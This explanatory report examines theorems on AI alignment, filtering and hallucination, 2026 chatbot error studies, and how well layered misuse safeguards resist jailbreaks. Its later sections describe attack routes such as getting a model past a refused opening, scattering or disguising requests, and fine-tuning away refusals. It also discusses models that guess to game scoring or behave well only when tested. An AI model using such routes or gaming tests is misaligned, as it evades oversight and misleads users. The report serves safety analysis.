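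Their theorem on output filters has a similar gap. It uses its own specially constructed definition of harm, under which a reply is harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. The puzzle is meant to represent harm that becomes apparent only when someone acts on the output, as with a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The comparison is fair, but the proof covers only replies that contain such puzzles.

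Dutt and colleagues combine their result about training with limits on filters to argue that if a filter can examine only $q$ replies to each prompt, the rate of harmful output can't fall below some positive number. This is true if the filter has to release one of the $q$ replies, since all of them might be harmful, but not if it may refuse to answer. Even when there is a minimum, it can be extremely small. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful and the filter recognises harm perfectly, the rate with 16 replies is $0.01^{16} = 10^{-32}$.

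They also give two more ambitious theorems but only sketch the proofs. One uses cryptography to construct harmful replies that no efficient filter can recognise. The other sets a minimum harm rate proportional to $d/m$, where $d$ measures how complicated the set of harmful replies is and $m$ is the number of queries the filter makes. The proof sketch has this fraction upside down, which would mean that more queries raise the minimum harm rate, so it needs repair before anyone relies on it. In their experiments harm levelled off above zero, but they identified harm by keywords and tried at most 64 queries. They say they have not shown alignment to be impossible.

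### Do the new algorithms of October 2026 change anything?

Some of these theorems assume that certain computations are hard, and in October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a famous assumption of this kind, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. The hypothesis held that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially, like $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$ (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, gives a short account). The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) takes time $2^{o(n)}$, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. The stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH, is therefore also false.

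The filtering theorems still hold, because they rest on different assumptions. Depending on the theorem, Ball and colleagues assume that time-lock puzzles exist, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), or that public-key encryption is secure. Breaking these in general would take something much closer to a polynomial-time algorithm, and an algorithm that takes less than exponential time can still be too slow to be practical. As an invented example, if the running time were $2^{n / \log_2 n}$, a problem with 10,000 variables would take around $2^{750}$ steps. Cryptographers have known for decades how to factor large numbers in less than exponential time, and they make up for it with longer keys.

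As Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the October results do not prove that P equals NP. Such a proof would mean that computers can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions they can check in polynomial time, and it would rule out one-way functions and public-key encryption. Almost all the cryptographic theorems in this section would then rest on false assumptions. The exception is a version in which the attacker and the model share a secret key as long as the hidden message and use it only once, which needs no hardness assumption.

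### Judging every possible program

Other arguments come from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to the property of never doing anything harmful, because some programs have it and others don't.

Suppose we had an algorithm that could detect perfectly whether a program is harmful. Take any program $Q$ and write a new program that first runs $Q$ in a sealed simulation and then, if $Q$ finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when $Q$ finishes, so we could use the detector to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so a perfect harm detector cannot exist.

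Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem to filters that have to judge computer code, and they acknowledge that it doesn't strictly hold for real machines, which have limited memory. A language model with a cap on its output always finishes, so in principle someone could check every possible prompt. This is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens.

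The more important reply is that a developer only has to build one program they can verify, rather than judge every possible program. A program that always prints "Please ask a doctor" is provably harmless, and an engineer could also verify the drug-name filter described earlier. A checker can also avoid the limits of Rice's theorem by approving a program only if it finds a proof of safety and rejecting everything else, including some safe programs. Many compilers already check for certain kinds of error this way.

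This removes the logical obstacle, but the practical one remains. Nobody has built a general-purpose language model with a proof that it does no harm, and no existing formal definition of harm is good enough to make such a proof useful.

### An unprovable fact about the wrong thing

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) of NIST, the American standards agency, uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that every set of guardrails has gaps. The proof follows a 1974 argument by Gregory Chaitin and concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".

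Suppose a checker could verify a proof of such a statement for some very large $n$. Then a short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found a proof that passed, and print the prompt $x$ that the proof is about. Writing $n$ into the program takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits for a million, and the rest of the program has the same length for every $n$. The program is therefore much shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs $x$, which contradicts the proved statement. So no sound checker can verify such a statement once $n$ is large enough, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

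This is a real theorem, but it is about whether a prompt has a short description, and a filter can block a prompt without determining this. Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy therefore doesn't follow. A filter that blocks every prompt lets no harmful one through, even though it can't prove the theorem's statement about a prompt's description either. The prompts in Vassilev's proof are in fact ones the policy already blocks, because the paper defines the set they come from that way. Another problem with the version for real systems, where prompts are limited, is that the statement is false in one of its two cases, so no checker should be expected to prove it.

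The paper's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails is sensible, but it is based on experience with jailbreaks rather than on Gödel's work.

### Worst cases and typical cases

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the strongest claims. It presents five "pillars of impossibility" that are supposed to show that AI cannot be both safe and highly capable. Some of them fail a simple check.

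According to one pillar of Yao's argument, safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible settings of a network's weights, meaning that a setting chosen at random has zero probability of being safe. But the proof sketch relies on a tiny change to the weights making a safe network unsafe, which only works for networks on the border between the two. A network that refuses every request by a wide margin still refuses after a tiny change. Yao's own experiment also found that 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) were safe by the paper's standard, which is a less than 1% chance of causing a hazard.

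Yao also argues that if only one behaviour counts as safe, it is one among an astronomical number of possible behaviours. This doesn't show that training can't find it, because training doesn't pick functions at random. By the same reasoning, nobody could train a network to add, since only one of all the possible functions is addition.

The claim about verification is more serious. Yao argues that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest of the problems where a single counterexample settles the matter. The proof turns any logical formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is always true, so a fast checker for all policies would also be a fast checker for all formulas. If P does not equal NP, no polynomial-time checker exists. (The paper also draws the cost of checking as growing exponentially. The October algorithms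 undermine that, at least when one measures the cost against the length of the policy's description.)

This worst-case result means that every checker is slow on some policies, but it doesn't establish how slow checkers are on typical ones. Engineers routinely solve large practical instances of problems that are intractable in the worst case. Yao argues that worst cases are the ones that matter in AI safety, because attackers and misaligned systems will look for them. That is a good reason to worry about the worst inputs, but the theorem is about the worst policies, and the developer chooses the policy. An attacker who can type anything into a model still can't replace it with one that is harder to verify. Yao's argument is stronger if training itself produces models that are hard to check, which is an empirical question.

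The theorem also doesn't rule out low failure rates. Yao extends it to systems with some permitted error, but only if the permitted rate is smaller than the smallest possible failure rate above zero. For a policy with 100 yes-or-no inputs, one bad input among all the combinations is a rate of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Yao then claims that a practical standard such as one failure in a billion falls inside the intractable zone for any sufficiently complex system. This is backwards, because the zone shrinks as the number of inputs grows. By the rule of three, a tester could check a rate of one in a billion with three billion random tests that produce no failures. This wouldn't take longer than the age of the universe, though it would be expensive and would reveal little about how the system handles attackers.

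### Goals that pass the same tests

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that tests can't show which goal a model has learned, because infinitely many goals are consistent with the results, no matter how many tests the model passes. For example, the goal could be "help the user" or "help the user until some condition arises that no test has included". Arvan thinks looking inside the model doesn't solve this problem, because researchers can only do that under a limited range of conditions too.

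Yao proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes all of them but causes a catastrophe on another input. The proof is simple because anyone who knows the tests can write down such a policy.

This is correct as a point about certainty, and it applies to everything else we learn from experience. The evidence that bread is nourishing also fits the theory that it is nourishing only until next Tuesday. People dismiss that theory because it is arbitrary, and a developer could dismiss most of the strange goals that fit a model's test results for the same reason. The argument therefore depends on whether any of the dangerous alternatives are plausible. "Behave well when someone is testing you" is much less arbitrary than "behave well until next Tuesday", particularly for a model that can often recognise a test. Arvan's argument shows that passing more tests of the same kind can't rule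 out such a goal, but not that the goal is likely.

### What the theorems rule out

The table sorts the arguments by what they establish if their assumptions hold.

| Argument | Main assumptions | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Part of the model stays bad after any prompt; prompts can be long; no outside filter | A promise that no prompt can bring out the behaviour |
| Glukhov and colleagues, on codes | The model can use any code; the filter sees only the output | An output filter that is both perfect and useful |
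| Ball and colleagues | Standard cryptography is secure | A fast filter that works for every possible model |
| Dutt and colleagues, on training | Training only rescales probabilities | Reaching exactly zero by such training |
| Rice's theorem | Unlimited memory | A perfect judge of all programs |
| Yao, on verification | P does not equal NP | A fast and exact safety check for all policies |
| Arvan | Only finitely many tests | Certainty about a model's goal |

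Vassilev's theorem is missing because it has no clear bearing on harmful prompts.

Every entry in the right-hand column describes a form of perfection. These results count against any guarantee that a general-purpose chatbot will never fail, but none of them prevents a developer from reaching a failure rate of one in a billion among ordinary users.

The risk is different with attackers because they can choose the prompt. How often they succeed in practice depends on how quickly a prompt raises the odds of failure, how long it is allowed to be and what the filters catch. Researchers have to measure these factors because no theorem gives their values. Some theorems about hallucination do set a lower limit on how often certain models make mistakes, even without an attack.

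## Must language models sometimes state falsehoods?

The two theorems that people often cite as proof that language models will always make things up are correct but limited. One sets a minimum error rate only for models that still closely imitate their training text, and the other doesn't show how often a model will be wrong.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies facts that follow no rule, such as a stranger's birthday. A model can know these facts only if it has read them, whereas anyone who can do arithmetic can work out whether 572 is less than 120,523.

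Kalai and Vempala's theorem depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a birthday that the text mentions only once. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the text. The reasoning is that if we pick one of the 1,000 statements at random and treat it as the last to arrive, the chance that none of the other 999 gives the same person's birthday is 200 in 1,000.

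A calibrated model has to match that proportion, so about 20% of the birthdays it generates must be ones it has never read. It can only guess these, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. It could play safe by repeating only birthdays from its training text, but it would then give them 100% of the probability when they make up only about 80% of what people write. Ignoring some small corrections, the theorem is

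$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration}.$$

Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because of the penalty $-\log p$. If the model gives new birthdays a total probability of $q$, the part of its average penalty that depends on $q$ is

$$-0.2\log q - 0.8\log(1-q).$$

If a model makes up a birthday with probability $q$, its expected log loss is lowest at $q = 0.2$, where it equals 0.50. At $q = 0.01$ the loss is 0.93, so a model that rarely made up birthdays would do worse at the task it is trained on.

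*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With the paper's corrections, the theorem sets no minimum error rate above zero for a calibrated model trained on 1,000 examples, but the minimum is about 18% with 100 million examples.

The lower bound doesn't cover every kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent journal articles, since most real articles are mentioned in many places. Invented references must therefore have another cause, such as a model too small to store everything it has read. According to *Innovation* (2026), the bound requires a calibrated model to hallucinate only if the share of unseen facts is larger than an error term, which shrinks as the number of possible statements grows.

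Kalai and colleagues also proved a more general result. Suppose statements, half of them true and half random errors, are sorted by whether the model gives each one a high enough probability. A calibrated base model generates errors at least about twice as often as it missorts these statements, provided that there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For birthdays that weren't in the training data, the sorting is no better than chance, so nearly everything the model generates about them is false. Reasoning can't supply those birthdays, but a better model can avoid other errors. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, counts letters reliably.

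### A truth designed to disagree

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the theory of computation instead of statistics. They number all the models and all the possible questions, then define the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number answers. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that number. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every later question, and likewise every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

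In this proof, Xu and colleagues define the truth after looking at the models' answers. The proof shows that no model could be right in every conceivable world, but it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about ours. Xu and colleagues also give concrete tasks that are too hard for real models, such as listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. For $n = 100$ there are about $10^{30}$ strings, so no model will finish the list, but a model could say so instead of giving a wrong list. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't cover models that can consult outside sources.

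Even if a model is wrong about infinitely many questions, users may almost never ask them. Suppose that half of the questions users ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long and so on, and that a model gets every question of more than 30 words wrong. There are infinitely many such questions, but they would make up only about one in a billion of those users ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough good training data can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even where every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. This isn't very reassuring in practice, because the theorem assumes nothing about how answers relate to questions, so the model might need to see nearly every likely question along with its answer.

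In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) conclude that models free of hallucination are "mathematically impossible". One of their arguments, based on Turing's work on the halting problem, is that a model that must answer yes or no to "Does this program finish?" will be wrong about infinitely many programs. That is true, but only because the model isn't allowed to say that it doesn't know. Refusing to answer does reveal incompleteness, as Mohsin and colleagues object, but a model that refuses hasn't said anything false.

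### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the researchers argue that it often doesn't because of how developers score their models.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train the model to bluff.

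They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, an error costs nine points.

The table shows how this works for a hypothetical model that is asked 1,000 questions. It has a 99% chance of being right on each of 700 questions, a 70% chance on each of 200 and a 10% chance on each of the last 100, and it can distinguish the three groups.

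| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with nine points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 843 | 157 | 0 | 843 | −570 |
| If at least 50% sure | 833 | 67 | 100 | 833 | 230 |
| If at least 90% sure | 693 | 7 | 300 | 693 | 630 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The model can avoid the first 90 errors by giving up only ten right answers. To avoid the next 60, it must give up another 140, and to avoid the last seven, it must give up all the rest. The best threshold depends on the use, since always guessing makes sense for a pub quiz player but not for a pharmacist.

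Saying "I don't know" also lets a model avoid the minimum error rate. In the birthday example, post-training could replace the 20% of answers that are made-up dates with "I don't know". The model would no longer match its training text, so its miscalibration would rise to 20 points and the minimum error rate would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it uses a database and a calculator to answer a fixed set of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else.

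A general chatbot has the harder task of detecting when it is likely to be wrong. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but reinforcement learning made it less so. Post-training can therefore make a model's confidence less useful for deciding when to abstain.

### How often chatbots were wrong in 2026

Recent error rates vary a lot between tests. In May 2026, the company Forum AI reported the results of asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. These figures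 don't form a trend, because the studies counted different things.

The largest test was *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It covered seven chatbots and AI search tools across 63 close races in the US midterm elections, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained something inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all types of question, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

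Innovating for the Public Good found errors or stale information in about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered about equally many questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. A mathematical limit that applies to every language model can't explain differences this large. States publish voting deadlines and newspapers repeat them, so they aren't obscure facts that appear once in an old document. But they change from one election to the next, so a model that relies on its training or on an old web page can easily be out of date.

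NPR covered the study in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) and asked the companies to comment. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarised their replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through its developer interface. The nonprofit responded that it had found those answers comparable to ones from the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to an experiment designed to elicit a particular response, apparently a separate test in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates. That objection doesn't apply to the voting questions, which were ordinary searches.

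A language model can give many wrong answers even on a topic that makes up a small share of its use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app in one week concerned elections or voting, or 5,100 in every million. Assuming a tenth of those included a question about how to vote, Claude would give 170 wrong answers per million conversations if it was wrong a third of the time.

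### What search adds

Search tools can help a model with rare or recent facts that it never saw in training, but they don't guarantee a correct answer. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and the models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. Those figures don't measure whether the answers were correct. In the nonprofit's study, the seven products gave about ten citations per answer on average, so many of their mistakes probably came from finding or reading the wrong page. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to guess will also guess when its search finds nothing useful.

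People using ordinary search engines make mistakes too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots asked about false stories debunked them roughly three-quarters of the time. One interviewee said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. No similar comparison exists for the voting questions, so it isn't clear whether the chatbots left voters worse informed than a search engine would have.

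### Which standard could a truthful chatbot meet?

Making falsehoods impossible is realistic only for a system that gives approved answers and otherwise declines. A chatbot could copy voting deadlines from a table that election officials maintain. As with the drug-name filter, an engineer could prove that this part gives the right deadlines if the table is correct, but the proof wouldn't cover the chatbot's other answers.

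For a general chatbot, the realistic standard is a limit on the failure rate, and no theorem rules out a low limit. The standard also needs to limit how often the chatbot may decline to answer, because otherwise a chatbot that never answered would pass. Declining has drawbacks too. In the voting study, 32% of Spanish questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. For voting rules, both limits could be strict, because testers can check every state's deadlines directly and an unsure chatbot can send people to the state's election office.

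Catching errors in time is harder. A voter who believes the deadline is later than it is may discover the mistake only after it has passed. A link to the official page helps only those who open it before the deadline.

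## How well do safeguards stop people from misusing a model?

No company has made a frontier model that skilled attackers can't misuse. The best developers have made misuse slow and difficult, but mainly in the few subjects they guard most closely. Researchers measure how much effort misuse takes by attacking real systems.

Developers have four layers of safeguards. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, check inputs and outputs with classifiers, and act against the accounts of people who repeatedly try to misuse the model.

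### Filtering the training data

The first layer of safeguards is filtering the training data. Before pretraining, the developer removes documents on topics such as making viruses more dangerous. If this works, no jailbreak can extract that knowledge, because the model never learned it.

Much of the science behind biological weapons also underlies vaccines, so a very strict filter would produce a model that knows little biology. A model with a search tool can also look up what the filter removed. Filtering is even less suited to preventing hacking, since a model that understands code well enough to repair a security flaw can probably find one too.

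### Refusal training

Refusal training makes a model more likely to decline harmful requests by training it on examples of them paired with good refusals, usually mixed with harmless requests and proper answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that safety training in Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open-weight models, mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply.

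This matters because a model chooses each token in light of the ones before it. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \times \cdots$$

Suppose that training cuts the probability of a compliant opening from 90% to 0.1% but doesn't change how the model continues after such an opening. Full harmful answers become 900 times rarer. But if an attacker gets the model past the opening, it is as likely to finish the harmful answer as it was before the training.

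Newer training methods suppress unsafe replies more strongly beyond the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that works in stages, and measures how strongly it suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Suppression averaged 9.0 over tokens 20 to 100, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. Frontier models have also improved. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Path to Astra*, 2026). But if ten different attacks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time.

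Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. In the biology tests from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, but it also refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier can block a harmful answer even when the main model would give it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. The developers start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow (explaining high-school chemistry, for example) and what to block (scaling up production of restricted chemicals). A language model without refusal training writes requests and replies of both kinds. The developers create more variants by paraphrasing, translating and adding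 known types of jailbreak, then train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the reply after every token and can stop it mid-sentence.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on the great majority of requests in a subject. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours, none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic probably could not have sold it.

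A more practical version of the classifiers covered chemical weapons. In automated tests with unfamiliar attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The bounty hunters' 3,000 hours of attacks were on a different version, and they never tested this one. In a public challenge that Anthropic opened in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

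Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each safeguard contributed, using a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The first figure is probably low because the attackers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the classifiers. The sample may therefore understate how much refusal training helps against more direct requests.

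### Checking the question and the answer together

Attackers could still evade these classifiers by scattering a request through harmless-looking material or getting the model to disguise its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that such attacks also made the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker may therefore get a wrong answer, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that better ones could reduce the model's competence less.

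Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the prompt. To save money, they then had a small classifier check all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to a larger one. The table shows how these systems did against human attackers. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

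| System | Attackers' queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Small classifier followed by a large one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Two vulnerabilities are too few to support a firm conclusion. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would turn up about four on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. The two newer systems together had seven vulnerabilities, compared with 15 expected at the older rate. That difference is less likely to be due to chance, although Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties between the tests.

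No bounty hunter found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues then built a final version whose first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. A probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already done most of the calculation. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of attacks on this version.

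The final version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, which cost about 50% more than the older system. If the older system added about 24% to running costs, the final one adds around 1%, so cost is no longer much of a reason to leave classifiers out. Wrong refusals are also rarer, but with the 24 billion weekly requests assumed earlier for ChatGPT, flagging 0.05% would still mean 12 million flagged requests a week, most of them presumably innocent.

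Anthropic ran these tests on its own classifiers, and outside testers don't always agree with developers about which requests a model should refuse. According to OpenAI, SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%.

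### Action against accounts

A company has to look at an account's behaviour over time to catch an attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking conversations. OpenAI's systems collect warning signs from an account and, once the account passes a threshold, send it for closer automated review and sometimes human review. The company may then monitor the account more closely, restrict what the model will do for it, or ban it. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

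A banned user may be able to open another account. A business may serve thousands of people through a single account, and OpenAI can then target the right person only if the business passes on an identifier. OpenAI describes enforcement against accounts as a coarse tool, since someone defending a computer network can look much like someone attacking it.

Companies also use accounts to give vetted people access to more of a model's capabilities. Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate a security flaw when it had its standard safeguards, and 92% in the configuration for approved defenders. The model can do the work, so the protection depends on OpenAI approving the right people and on nobody stealing their accounts.

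### The price of a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards by timing how long its experts take to break them. By late 2025, the experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It took an expert 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading model and more than seven hours to get them from another released six months later.

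That progress was mostly confined to biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking the same model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

Seven hours is one working day for an expert. A novice would need far longer to find a jailbreak, but could use one that an expert had published. Expert time may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

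For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that combines known types of jailbreak and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then estimated how many dollars an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a strategy that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
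|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The high figures apply only to FAR.AI's toolkit. A universal jailbreak found since then got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. FAR.AI also assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

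The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence found a similar pattern when it tried 7,826 harmful requests on Claude models for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reported that requests disguised in a fixed way almost always failed. Most successes came from attacks that adjust after each failure.

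The low figures are more worrying, because someone Claude refuses to help can try Grok. Strong safeguards on one model protect the public only to the extent that other models are less capable or also well protected.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest to safeguard because the attacker controls the computer they run on. A company's classifiers run on its own servers, so someone who has downloaded the model can use it without them. The developer also has no account to ban. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can cheaply remove it with fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. If researchers discover a weakness, the developer can't fix or recall the copies people already have. EleutherAI's post *Deep Ignorance* therefore argues that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only when users have to go through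 an interface that the developer monitors.

This makes filtering the training data more attractive. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, to test the effect of filtering out text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker would, by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text in up to 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

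Three hundred million tokens is roughly 2,000 books. Training a model of this size on them takes about $6 \times 6.9 \times 10^9 \times 3 \times 10^8 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which a single high-end chip can do in less than a day. An attacker's main difficulty would be finding enough relevant text. The experiment also doesn't show how well filtering would work on a frontier model, which is far larger and better at reasoning from the knowledge that remains.

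The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool, which is the clearest limit of filtering. In a University of Oxford announcement (2025), the study's co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That seems too strong, given what the models could do with a search tool.

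Results from biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, are less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could, in some cases, quickly restore knowledge filtered out of the training data. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models but might not withstand fine-tuning. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers instead of blocking them, and warns that language models can help people undo it.

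Safeguards on closed models may mostly delay misuse. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use those months to repair software and prepare for attackers who have similarly capable models without safeguards.

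### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tested most of these layers in practice in 2026. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that defend software and infrastructure, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On June 9 it released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Approved defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

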